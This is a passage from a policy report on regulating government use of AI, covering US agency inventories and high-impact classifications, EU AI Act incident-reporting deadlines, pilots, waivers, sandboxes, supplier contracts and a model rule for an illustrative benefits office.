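An agency can also avoid the seven practices by deciding that a use is not high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies kept 175 of these in the class with stricter rules, removed 32 and added eight. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, including machine learning that helps FBI field offices sort threats. FedScoop counted 110 uses in the 2025 inventories that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, compared with 445 that stayed high-impact.

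Some of these decisions are sensible, such as the Department of Energy's two, which were about Microsoft's Copilot (a general office assistant) and a tool for building versions of it. Most of the disputes are about whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision. Agencies often argue that it is not, because a person decides.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) makes this argument about towers that scan the border and alert agents when they detect a person. It says the AI merely gives an alert. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objects that the alerts determine where agents go, because agents cannot watch the whole border themselves. She also argues that people cannot judge independently once they have seen an AI's output. The experiments on human review support a weaker version of this claim. Wrong advice often misleads people,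 but the caseworkers in Colorado largely ignored a risk score they distrusted.

The memorandum's wording supports Froude on one point. A use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", and "a principal basis" does not have to be the only one. But under the memorandum, AI can also contribute to a decision without being a principal basis for it. Whether a tool is a principal basis depends on how staff use it, which an agency can measure.

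Suppose reviewers at the benefits office send 600 of the 1,210 flagged applications to investigators, while other staff refer 90 of the 8,790 unflagged ones. A flagged applicant is then nearly 50 times as likely to face an investigation. Some of that difference would exist without the model, because flagged applications contain more real problems. The office could find out how much by hiding the flags on a random sample of cases. If most of the difference disappeared in the sample, the office could hardly deny that the model was a principal basis for investigations.

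Friedler suggests asking whether AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to determine. This test would close the gap, but it would also cover minor tools, such as a search function that a caseworker uses once. An agency could use a shorter assessment for those.

An inspector general has already challenged one such decision. Managers at the Small Business Administration (SBA) said that a pilot system for detecting fraud in pandemic loans was not high-impact, even though its model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, as FedScoop reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The pilot was also missing from the agency's inventory. The memorandum lists detecting fraud in government services as a presumed high-impact use, and the benefits office's model does much the same job.

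Central guidance can also narrow the class of uses that need extra controls. The list includes screening job applicants, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably does not need those controls (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026)).

In the EU, a supplier that decides its listed system is exempt must still register it in the public database. The July amendments reduced the information required, according to Steptoe, but outsiders can still see that the system exists and that its supplier claimed an exemption. US agencies are also supposed to publish a summary of each exemption decision and the reason for it, but they do not always do so.

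### What changed after April

DHS published its update in July, more than three months late. It had by then filled in most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found several odd changes:

- Customs and Border Protection took a tool for checking travellers' identity out of the high-impact class without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard details it had published before.
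- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled its licence-plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. Small, short pilots are exempt from the practices.
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews had been live since June 2025. The previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.
- The department retired three high-impact tools. One was ICE's "Hurricane Score", which had rated people from one to five since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond.

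By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration moved a screening tool into the high-impact class and described its safeguards, but marked an appeal process as not applicable. A policy analyst pointed out that the tool could contribute to someone being detained or stopped from travelling.

Retiring the Hurricane Score may be the most important change for the people it affected, but DHS did not publicly explain the decision. Other agencies that score people's risk of absconding could benefit from knowing whether the tool was inaccurate, biased or just unused.

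In September DHS loosened its own AI rules. The revised directive, published in October, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Waivers must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy.

The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, although a law passed in 2022 required it to publish one every year. FedScoop reported that GAO criticised the agency in May for not consistently following the reporting rules. By September the SBA still had no final AI strategy and had not convened the governance board that the memorandum requires. It accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which will stay open until it shows evidence of the changes.

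### What public registers can show

The US inventories are among the most extensive public records of government AI, but they are a poor measure of how fast its use is growing. Brookings found that the number of uses rose 69% in 2025 to more than 3,600. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the rise at 105%. Their 2025 totals are about the same, but GovExec compared this with 1,757 uses in 2024 and Brookings with about 2,130. NASA's entries jumped from 18 to 425 mainly because it began to list research projects. Agencies may also report some common uses, such as scheduling meetings, just once for the whole agency (*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026)).

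Inventories can also be complete without being informative. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), GAO found in February that DHS's inventory contained the required information, but the entries included little about how well immigration enforcement tools worked. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) judged in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department had failed to meet even minimal transparency standards. GAO reported before the April deadline and checked whether the required fields were present, so both findings can be right.

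Canada's published assessments let outsiders see how a department answered each question and what impact level resulted. The UK's records describe individual tools in some depth, but they go out of date, as the one for GOV.UK Chat did. A register would be more useful to claimants if each entry gave the date and result of the latest test, the number of people affected and how to appeal. The benefits office could publish these facts about its model in a few lines. It might withhold the features that trigger a flag, but publishing its rate of wrong flags would not help anyone cheat.

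### Which incidents the EU will require agencies to report

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national regulator. An incident is serious if a system's malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents*).

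| Incident | Latest report after the provider learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach that harms people in several EU countries | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and the provider must report as soon as it finds a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. An agency that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the regulator. If it can't reach the provider, it must make the full report itself.

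The definition fits some failures in public services badly. In the earlier example, a faulty update wrongly flagged 80 extra people who were paid weekly. If the fault had discriminated unlawfully against disabled people, it would probably count as a breach of fundamental rights, and a report would be due within 15 days. But if it only delayed payments to people paid weekly, the office might not have to report it, even if some of them missed their rent. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance covers systems that "may cause" serious harm as well as those that have caused it. The Act's definition requires actual harm, so an agency cannot yet be sure whether to report a near miss.

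The Commission published the guidance as a draft in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have issued it.

The starting date of the reporting duty is also not entirely clear. The deferral covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The reporting duty is in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so the duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Agencies can already use contracts to require suppliers to report serious incidents to them on the same timetable.

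Orrick notes that if one company developed both an AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on, the Commission's AI Office will supervise the system and receive the reports. This would include a chatbot sold by the developer of its language model. National regulators will handle most other systems.

Elsewhere, agencies have fewer duties to report AI incidents to outside bodies. The US memorandum sets no deadline for such reports. EU and UK data protection law requires organisations to report many personal data breaches within 72 hours, but a wrong score or a bad answer from an AI system is not usually a personal data breach.

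### Shared databases and missing reports

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025. Its 29 criteria include what happened, what harm resulted and which system was involved, and seven are mandatory for anyone who uses the framework. The EU's draft guidance is meant to align with it, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. A shared format would let a benefits agency in one country search for faults that an agency in another has already found in the same supplier's model. But the framework is voluntary, so it doesn't require anyone to report incidents.

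The OECD also compiles a public monitor of AI incidents from news stories, so it favours incidents that journalists can see. New York's chatbot received wide coverage because anyone could type in a question. An audit uncovered VA's defective letters to bereaved families, and an applicant wrongly flagged by a model may never know that one was used.

Nobody knows what share of AI incidents in public services goes unreported. Hospitals have had internal reporting systems for years, but in 2012 the US health department's inspector general compared those systems with a review of patients' records and found that staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Often they had not thought the event needed reporting. AI errors are likely to be harder to recognise than a fall or a wrong dose, so there is little reason to expect a better rate. If the benefits office had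 50 harmful errors a year and staff reported 14% of them, it would hear of seven. If reports rose to ten the next year, the model might have got worse, or staff might have become more willing to report errors.

### What aviation does differently

US aviation has a confidential reporting scheme alongside its compulsory accident reports. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter for details. They then remove the names, add the report to a public database and warn the aviation regulator or the manufacturer about urgent hazards. The regulator generally does not fine or suspend people for unintentional violations they report within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The scheme has received more than two million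 reports.

A similar scheme for public-service AI could collect warnings that now stay inside an agency. In the four-day fault at the benefits office, a reviewer noticed three similar wrong flags on the second day and told nobody. A reviewer who fears looking slow or disloyal might still send a short form to an outside body. That body could also notice when three agencies with the same supplier report the same problem, a pattern that no single agency could see.

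The comparison has limits. Pilots have strong reasons to report because they share the danger when something goes wrong and want to protect their licences. A caseworker who clears a wrong flag has little to gain from writing about it. Pilots also usually know that a near miss has happened, whereas a caseworker may never learn that a decision was wrong. Because reporting is voluntary, the scheme can reveal kinds of hazard but not how common they are.

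A confidential scheme can keep a reviewer's name secret, but the agency still has to tell the people harmed, in this case the 80 applicants it wrongly flagged. Compulsory reports suit serious harm, where a regulator needs names and dates. Confidential reports suit near misses, and an agency could start collecting them through a shared mailbox run by an auditor or ombudsman, provided that the agency's managers could not read it.

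## Writing rules that protect people without blocking adoption

Following these rules takes staff time, and Vought told US agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that slow the adoption of AI. How much removing them would speed adoption depends on what is slowing agencies down.

### What holds agencies back

EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), by the national audit offices of 11 European countries and Israel, recorded the main barriers to public-sector AI in each country. In 2025 GAO asked 12 US federal agencies about their difficulties with generative AI.

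| Barrier | Countries, out of 12 (EUROSAI) | US agencies, out of 12 (GAO) |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 11 | 6 |
| Infrastructure and technology | 8 | 8 |
| Money | 8 | 7 |
| Law and policy | 6 | 10 |

The two studies in the last row seem to disagree sharply because they counted different things. The six countries reported gaps in their laws and rules. The ten US agencies said existing policy might not account for generative AI or might obstruct it, and the examples were mostly general rules on privacy, cybersecurity and buying technology. Three agencies, for instance, reported delays while commercial AI services waited for a security authorisation.

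Some of these general rules hinder safety work. US agencies need advance approval for some surveys of the public, and getting it can take six to nine months, according to Brookings. An agency that wanted to ask claimants whether its chatbot had misled them could still be waiting for approval when the chatbot's first release ends.

Other surveys also put practical problems near the top of the list of barriers. In a 2026 survey of US agency leaders by the consultancy EY, 48% named difficulty connecting AI to existing systems and 44% named skills gaps, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Struggle to Scale AI Amid Legacy Tech, Skills Gaps, Survey Finds*. In the UK, 28% of central government systems met the criteria for end-of-life systems in 2024 (techUK's *Challenges and opportunities for AI adoption in government* (2025)). Legal worries also matter in the UK, where they ranked third among the barriers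 in an earlier survey of 87 public bodies, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Legal risks are keeping Government bodies from embracing AI, survey shows*.

These figures measure how many people named a barrier, not how much delay it caused. None of the surveys compared similar agencies under stricter and looser rules, so they can't show how much faster adoption would be with fewer safeguards. But they suggest that an agency with no AI-specific duties would often still lack the staff, systems and money to use AI well.

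### The cost of not knowing the rule

Complying with a rule takes staff time, and uncertainty about what it requires can cause further delay or lead them to abandon a project. OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* reports that procurement officials are often unsure whether they may use AI, and fear that a losing bidder could challenge the result. It also finds that governments often treat most AI projects as high-risk, and that they over-correct after publicised failures.

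Suppose ten teams at the illustrative benefits office each want a low-risk tool that would save 500 hours a year. Under a clear rule, each team spends 25 hours on compliance, or 250 hours in total. Under a vague rule, each spends 60 hours on meetings and legal advice, and four then give up. The office then spends 600 hours and loses 2,000 hours of savings a year. Abolishing the clear rule would save at most 250 hours, while replacing the vague rule with the clear one would save 2,350 in the first year.

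Governments can create this uncertainty themselves by setting a deadline before they have explained how to meet it. For example, an agency preparing for the European Union's original deadline for high-risk AI would have had to guess what the missing technical standards would require.

### Scaled duties and pre-approved uses

Rules that scale duties to a tool's risk require little work for harmless tools. This approach is less common than its popularity in official documents suggests. The OECD cites a 2023 analysis by the consultancy Deloitte in which risk-weighted policies made up only 2% of the AI initiatives in an international database, although that database covers much more than government's own use of AI.

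Scaled duties are weakest at the boundary between classes. If the strict class requires 1,700 hours of work from a team and the class below requires 25, the team has a strong reason to argue that its system belongs in the lower one. US agencies have already moved some uses out of the high-impact class, for both good and bad reasons. An intermediate class makes the gap smaller, and the classification is more trustworthy if someone outside the project decides it and later checks how staff actually use the tool.

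Pre-approval goes further by letting teams know in advance what they may do. CDDO, for example, proposes exempting common low- and medium-risk uses from a special board review. Vought similarly asks US agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. The benefits office's own list of pre-approved uses might include this entry: "Staff may use the approved assistant to search published guidance if they enter no personal data and do not rely on its answer to decide a claim."

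CDDO offers no figures on whether pre-approval speeds up adoption. Pre-approval can fail when a tool gradually changes until its approval no longer fits. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) from MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, describes a weight-loss service whose features each seemed low-risk. Experts at a workshop considered the features together, including a memory of past conversations and advice tailored to a person's condition, and thought the product looked more like a medical device than a wellness app. A list of approved uses therefore needs conditions as well as product names, and the owner should check the whole tool against those conditions whenever it gains a feature.

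### Pilots and waivers

Vought exempts a pilot from the minimum practices for high-impact AI on four conditions:

- the pilot is limited in scale and duration
- the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally
- people can opt in and out, when possible
- the agency still follows the minimum practices where practicable.

The exemption is sensible because an agency can't fully describe a system's real-world effects before trying it. But the memorandum does not define "limited". If the benefits office ran its original model on 5% of applications for a year and called this a pilot, the model would process 26,000 applications and wrongly flag about 2,500 people. The opt-out would protect nobody, because a fraud check can't usefully be voluntary.

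The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) names pilots that move gradually into live use without proper controls as one of the main pitfalls. The reverse can also happen, as when a US immigration agency relabelled its working licence-plate reader as a pilot. Brookings found that nearly 60% of federal AI uses with a known status were in a pilot or an earlier stage, so the exemption for pilots could matter widely, although most of those uses are not high-impact and would not need it.

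A limit on the number of people and a fixed end date would close most of this gap. The system should switch off on that date unless someone approves the next stage, so that the pilot isn't extended by default.

A waiver excuses a particular system from a particular duty. Under Vought's memorandum, the chief AI officer must explain in writing why fulfilling the duty would put people's safety or rights at greater risk overall, or would unacceptably hinder the agency's essential work. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to the White House budget office within 30 days, and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reason for it.

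Agencies have rarely used waivers. In April 2026, FedScoop found that the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies using one. The waiver exempted a document search tool from independent review, even though the department did not class the tool as high-impact. The National Archives plans to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

Few waivers might mean that the duties are manageable, or that agencies find it easier to reclassify a system, which frees it from all the duties at once. Reclassifying a system should therefore require at least as much evidence as a waiver, and the same yearly check. Waivers also need a final end date, because an official can currently renew them every year indefinitely.

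### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a developer tests a system under a regulator's supervision. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up a sandbox or join one. The developer and the regulator agree on a plan, and the regulator can stop the tests if it finds serious risks that the developer can't reduce. A developer that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith is not given administrative fines for breaching the Act, but must still compensate anyone it harms.

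The MHRA's sandbox, the AI Airlock, has already produced evidence that a regulator could use. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and included a tool by the company Tortus that writes up medical consultations. One safeguard, meant to block attempts to manipulate the tool, worked in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because users weren't trying to manipulate the tool. Another, which removes invented content, worked in both settings. Under a rule that accepted only virtual tests, a regulator would have given both safeguards equal credit.

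However, the Airlock is small, choosing only seven products from 51 applications. An independent evaluation found that participants were very satisfied, but they most consistently asked for MHRA to turn the findings into clearer guidance. Satisfaction doesn't measure safety, and participants have reason to like a scheme that gives them access to the regulator. A third phase is now open to academics and other developers as well as device manufacturers, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock*.

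The best-known statistical evidence on sandboxes comes from finance and has a similar limitation. Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche found that firms that entered the UK financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards than comparable firms outside it, and were about 50% more likely to raise any. Investors may have treated admission as a sign of quality. The study measured funding, so it does not show whether customers lost less money or received better services.

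A sandbox for public services should report how many people the tests affected, how many errors staff found and which rules changed as a result. If it publishes its findings, agencies that didn't get a place can use them too.

### Changes agreed in advance

A medical device that uses AI may need frequent updates, and a full review of each one would delay improvements. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan go through the normal process.

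The UK has not formally adopted such plans, and the MHRA's report recommends guidance on what they may cover. One difficulty is that a device built on another company's language model can change its behaviour without any update that the manufacturer could have listed. The threshold is also hard to choose, because a harmless change can be statistically detectable, while one that is dangerous to a few patients can be too small to detect reliably.

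A plan can also let a model get worse gradually. Suppose the benefits office lets its supplier update the model whenever sensitivity, the share of real cases the model finds, drops by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. Five updates could lower sensitivity from 80% to 75%, and the model would then miss 15 more of the 300 real cases every week. The plan should require comparing each new version with the one that passed the original test.

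The idea would suit routine changes in a benefits service, such as new payment rates every April or a new payslip format from a large employer. The office could agree on the test cases and pass marks months ahead, without time pressure. It should not use such a plan to change who gets human review. One Airlock workshop considered whether a plan could reduce, in stages, how many of an AI system's results clinicians confirm, but this would change the safeguard as well as the software.

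### Outcomes or methods?

A rule can require an outcome, such as a maximum rate of wrongly delayed payments, and let the agency decide how to achieve it. This avoids prescribing a test that a new kind of AI soon makes useless. The same requirement can also apply to both staff and software. In the Airlock, some experts wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians acknowledged that they could not guarantee that themselves.

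Under an outcome rule, an agency may improve its reported figures without improving the service. Penalties for payment errors in US food assistance give states a reason to refuse doubtful cases, and New York's technology office left some questions out of its chatbot's accuracy figure. An outcome rule for benefits should therefore cover wrong refusals as well as wrong payments, and someone outside the project should choose the sample to be checked.

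Rules based on outcomes work poorly for rare disasters, because the evidence arrives after the harm. Regulators shouldn't wait for thousands of missed payments to learn that an agency can't turn its system off. Rules should therefore require a tested kill switch, but they can leave other choices, such as which fairness software to use, to the agency.

### Contract terms that bind suppliers

A rule addressed to an agency has little effect if only the supplier can carry it out. The agency can pass some duties on through the contract:

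| Term | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The agency keeps its data, including any cleaning and labelling | A new supplier has to start again, so the agency can't afford to leave |
| The supplier may not train its commercial products on the data without permission | Claimants' information ends up serving another purpose |
| The agency may test the live system at any time and publish the results | The supplier can forbid or delay an embarrassing test |
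| The supplier gives notice of changes and keeps the old version running during tests | The agency has to choose between an untested model and no model |
| The supplier keeps logs and helps to trace affected cases, even after the contract ends | The agency can't find the people it harmed |

Vought recommends the first two, along with terms on monitoring and continuous improvement. The others follow from failures that agencies have had to fix.

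Such terms help only if the agency has staff who can tell whether the supplier is following them. The National Audit Office points to the imbalance between large technology companies and the officials who deal with them, and says government needs people who can "cut through the 'hype'". US officials told GAO they had trouble reaching technical experts when buying AI, according to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026).

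Agencies could learn from one another's contracts, but FedScoop reported that four large US buyers, including the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, told GAO they were not prepared to share lessons because their policies didn't require staff to collect them. A central body that negotiates once for hundreds of councils also has much more power to change a large supplier's standard terms than a small council, which has little.

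A supplier's compensation payment to the agency does not help a claimant who missed the rent, so the agency's duty to repair the harm should not depend on whether it can recover the money from the supplier.

### Protecting people who report failures

Staff and contractors often see a fault before any auditor does. Whistleblowing laws forbid employers to dismiss or punish them for certain reports. EU law extends this protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act. US law protects federal employees who disclose, among other things, a breach of the law, gross mismanagement or a specific danger to public safety.

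These laws fit AI faults imperfectly. A caseworker who suspects that a model is wrong about people with irregular earnings may not know whether that breaks any law. A dismissed worker may also wait years for protection, so someone with a mortgage may reasonably stay silent.

Allowing staff to raise concerns is not enough if nobody has to respond. Robodebt continued for almost three years after Colleen Taylor took her concerns to the head of her department. EU law requires an organisation to acknowledge a whistleblower's report within seven days and give feedback within three months, but in three months the benefits office would process about 130,000 applications. For a fault in a live system, a better rule would require someone outside the project to reply in writing within a week and, if the system stays on, to record why.

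### A model rule for the benefits office

The following rule combines the more promising parts of these designs. It covers the office's scoring model and uses numbers from the illustrative calculations in earlier sections.

1. **Owner.** One named official answers for the model and its results. The duty officer can switch it off without the owner's permission.
2. **Stop conditions.** Before release, the office publishes the results that will make it stop. It will switch the model off if the model wrongly flags more than 2.7% of sound applications, finds no more real cases than staff do alone, or causes an unlawful decision. Each week staff check 50 decisions chosen at random.
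3. **First release.** The model handles at most 500 applications a week for 12 weeks. It then switches off unless the owner and the assurance board approve the next stage in writing.
4. **Fallback.** Staff rehearse working without the model before release and once more during the first year.
5. **Reporting.** Staff report suspected faults to the duty officer the same day. The office reports a critical or serious incident to an outside auditor within three working days, even if it does not know the cause, and writes to the people affected within ten.

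Limiting the first release makes the possible harm predictable. Of 6,000 applications, about 5,820 would be sound, so the model could wrongly flag about 157 people before it exceeded the 2.7% limit for the whole stage. If staff checked 600 decisions in those 12 weeks and found none seriously wrong, the rule of three would put the true rate of serious errors below about 0.5%.

This is an illustrative estimate of the work in the first year:

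| Duty | Hours for the scoring model | Hours for a low-risk tool | What the low-risk tool can omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, two hours a week | 104 | 5 | Regular meetings |
| Writing and publishing stop conditions | 40 | 5 | Publication |
| Checking 50 decisions a week, half an hour each | 1,300 | 12 | Everything but an hour's check each month |
| Managing the first release, five hours a week | 60 | 0 | The whole duty |
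| Two rehearsals for eight staff, with preparation | 140 | 0 | The whole duty |
| Reporting | 60 | 3 | Reports to the auditor |
| Total | 1,704 | 25 | |

The estimate leaves out the impact assessment, the tests before release and the reviewers who screen flags. At the office's usual staff costs, 1,704 hours come to about £35,000, or just under one full-time post. The work averages about 12 seconds for each of the 520,000 applications a year. If the model helps staff find 120 more real cases a week, the rule takes about 16 minutes of staff time for each extra case.

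About three-quarters of the time goes on checking real decisions for errors, so an office that tried to cut bureaucracy by shortening every form would save little. Dropping the checks would save more time, but the office then couldn't tell whether it had met its own stop conditions.

The low-risk tool in the table might search the office's manuals for staff. It still needs an owner and an off switch, since someone has to notice when it starts giving outdated answers. If staff begin to copy its answers into letters to claimants, the use has changed and the fuller duties should apply.

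The rule would burden small agencies much more, because the duties other than checking take 404 hours however many applications arrive. An office with 100 applications a week would spend nearly five minutes per application on these duties, compared with three seconds at the larger office. Several small offices could share an owner's support staff, a set of test cases and a rehearsal plan, or a central body could provide them.

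### Does regulation deny people better services?

People who want faster adoption argue that delay also harms people. A family that waits for a benefit while its agency is still assessing an AI tool is harmed by the wait, though no incident report will mention it. Good evidence shows that some tools help. In the US child protection trial, for example, injuries fell when teams could consult a risk score, so a rule that kept the tool out would have left more children hurt.

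The evidence that most AI projects bring such benefits is much weaker. The OECD reports that an AI system in Peru cut the time to draft court protection measures for victims of domestic violence from three hours to 40 seconds. But a draft doesn't protect a victim until a judge acts on it, and the National Audit Office warns that speeding up one step does not automatically speed up the whole process. According to a UK government review that the OECD quotes, only 8% of AI projects showed measurable benefits. Some of the others may have brought benefits that nobody measured, but an agency that hasn't shown a benefit can't say how much people lose when its project is delayed.

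The harm from a delay, like the harm from a shutdown, depends on the task. Investigators can later look for many of the cases a fraud model would have found, but people entitled to a benefit need the money now. A strict limit on the first release is easier to justify for the fraud model, as long as staff can check the grants before payment.

Good evidence supports the complaint that human processes get less scrutiny than AI. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model, and VA's staff made costly errors of their own. This is a reason to test the human process too, and to reduce the duties on AI only where a fair comparison shows that the AI does better.

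Those who favour firmer rules argue that exemptions tend to become permanent. New York's chatbot, for example, still carried its beta label about two years after launch. No one appears to have counted how often this happens, and the US waivers are too new and too few to settle the question. An automatic end date imposes so little burden that it is worth having even if the problem is fairly rare.

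They also argue that a scandal sets adoption back further than any rule. The OECD's account of over-correction supports part of this. Brookings reports that about half of Americans are now more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% four years earlier, but that change could have many causes besides government failures. The Dutch childcare scandal did not stop Amsterdam from trying AI on welfare applications, though it made the city far more careful. Nobody has measured how many useful projects scandals have prevented, or whether rules have prevented more.

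A government could gather better evidence when it introduces its next rule. If it had 40 benefits offices, it could apply the rule to 20, chosen at random, and to the rest a year later. During that year it could compare how long each group took to release new tools, how many decisions in a random sample were wrong, and how long claimants waited.
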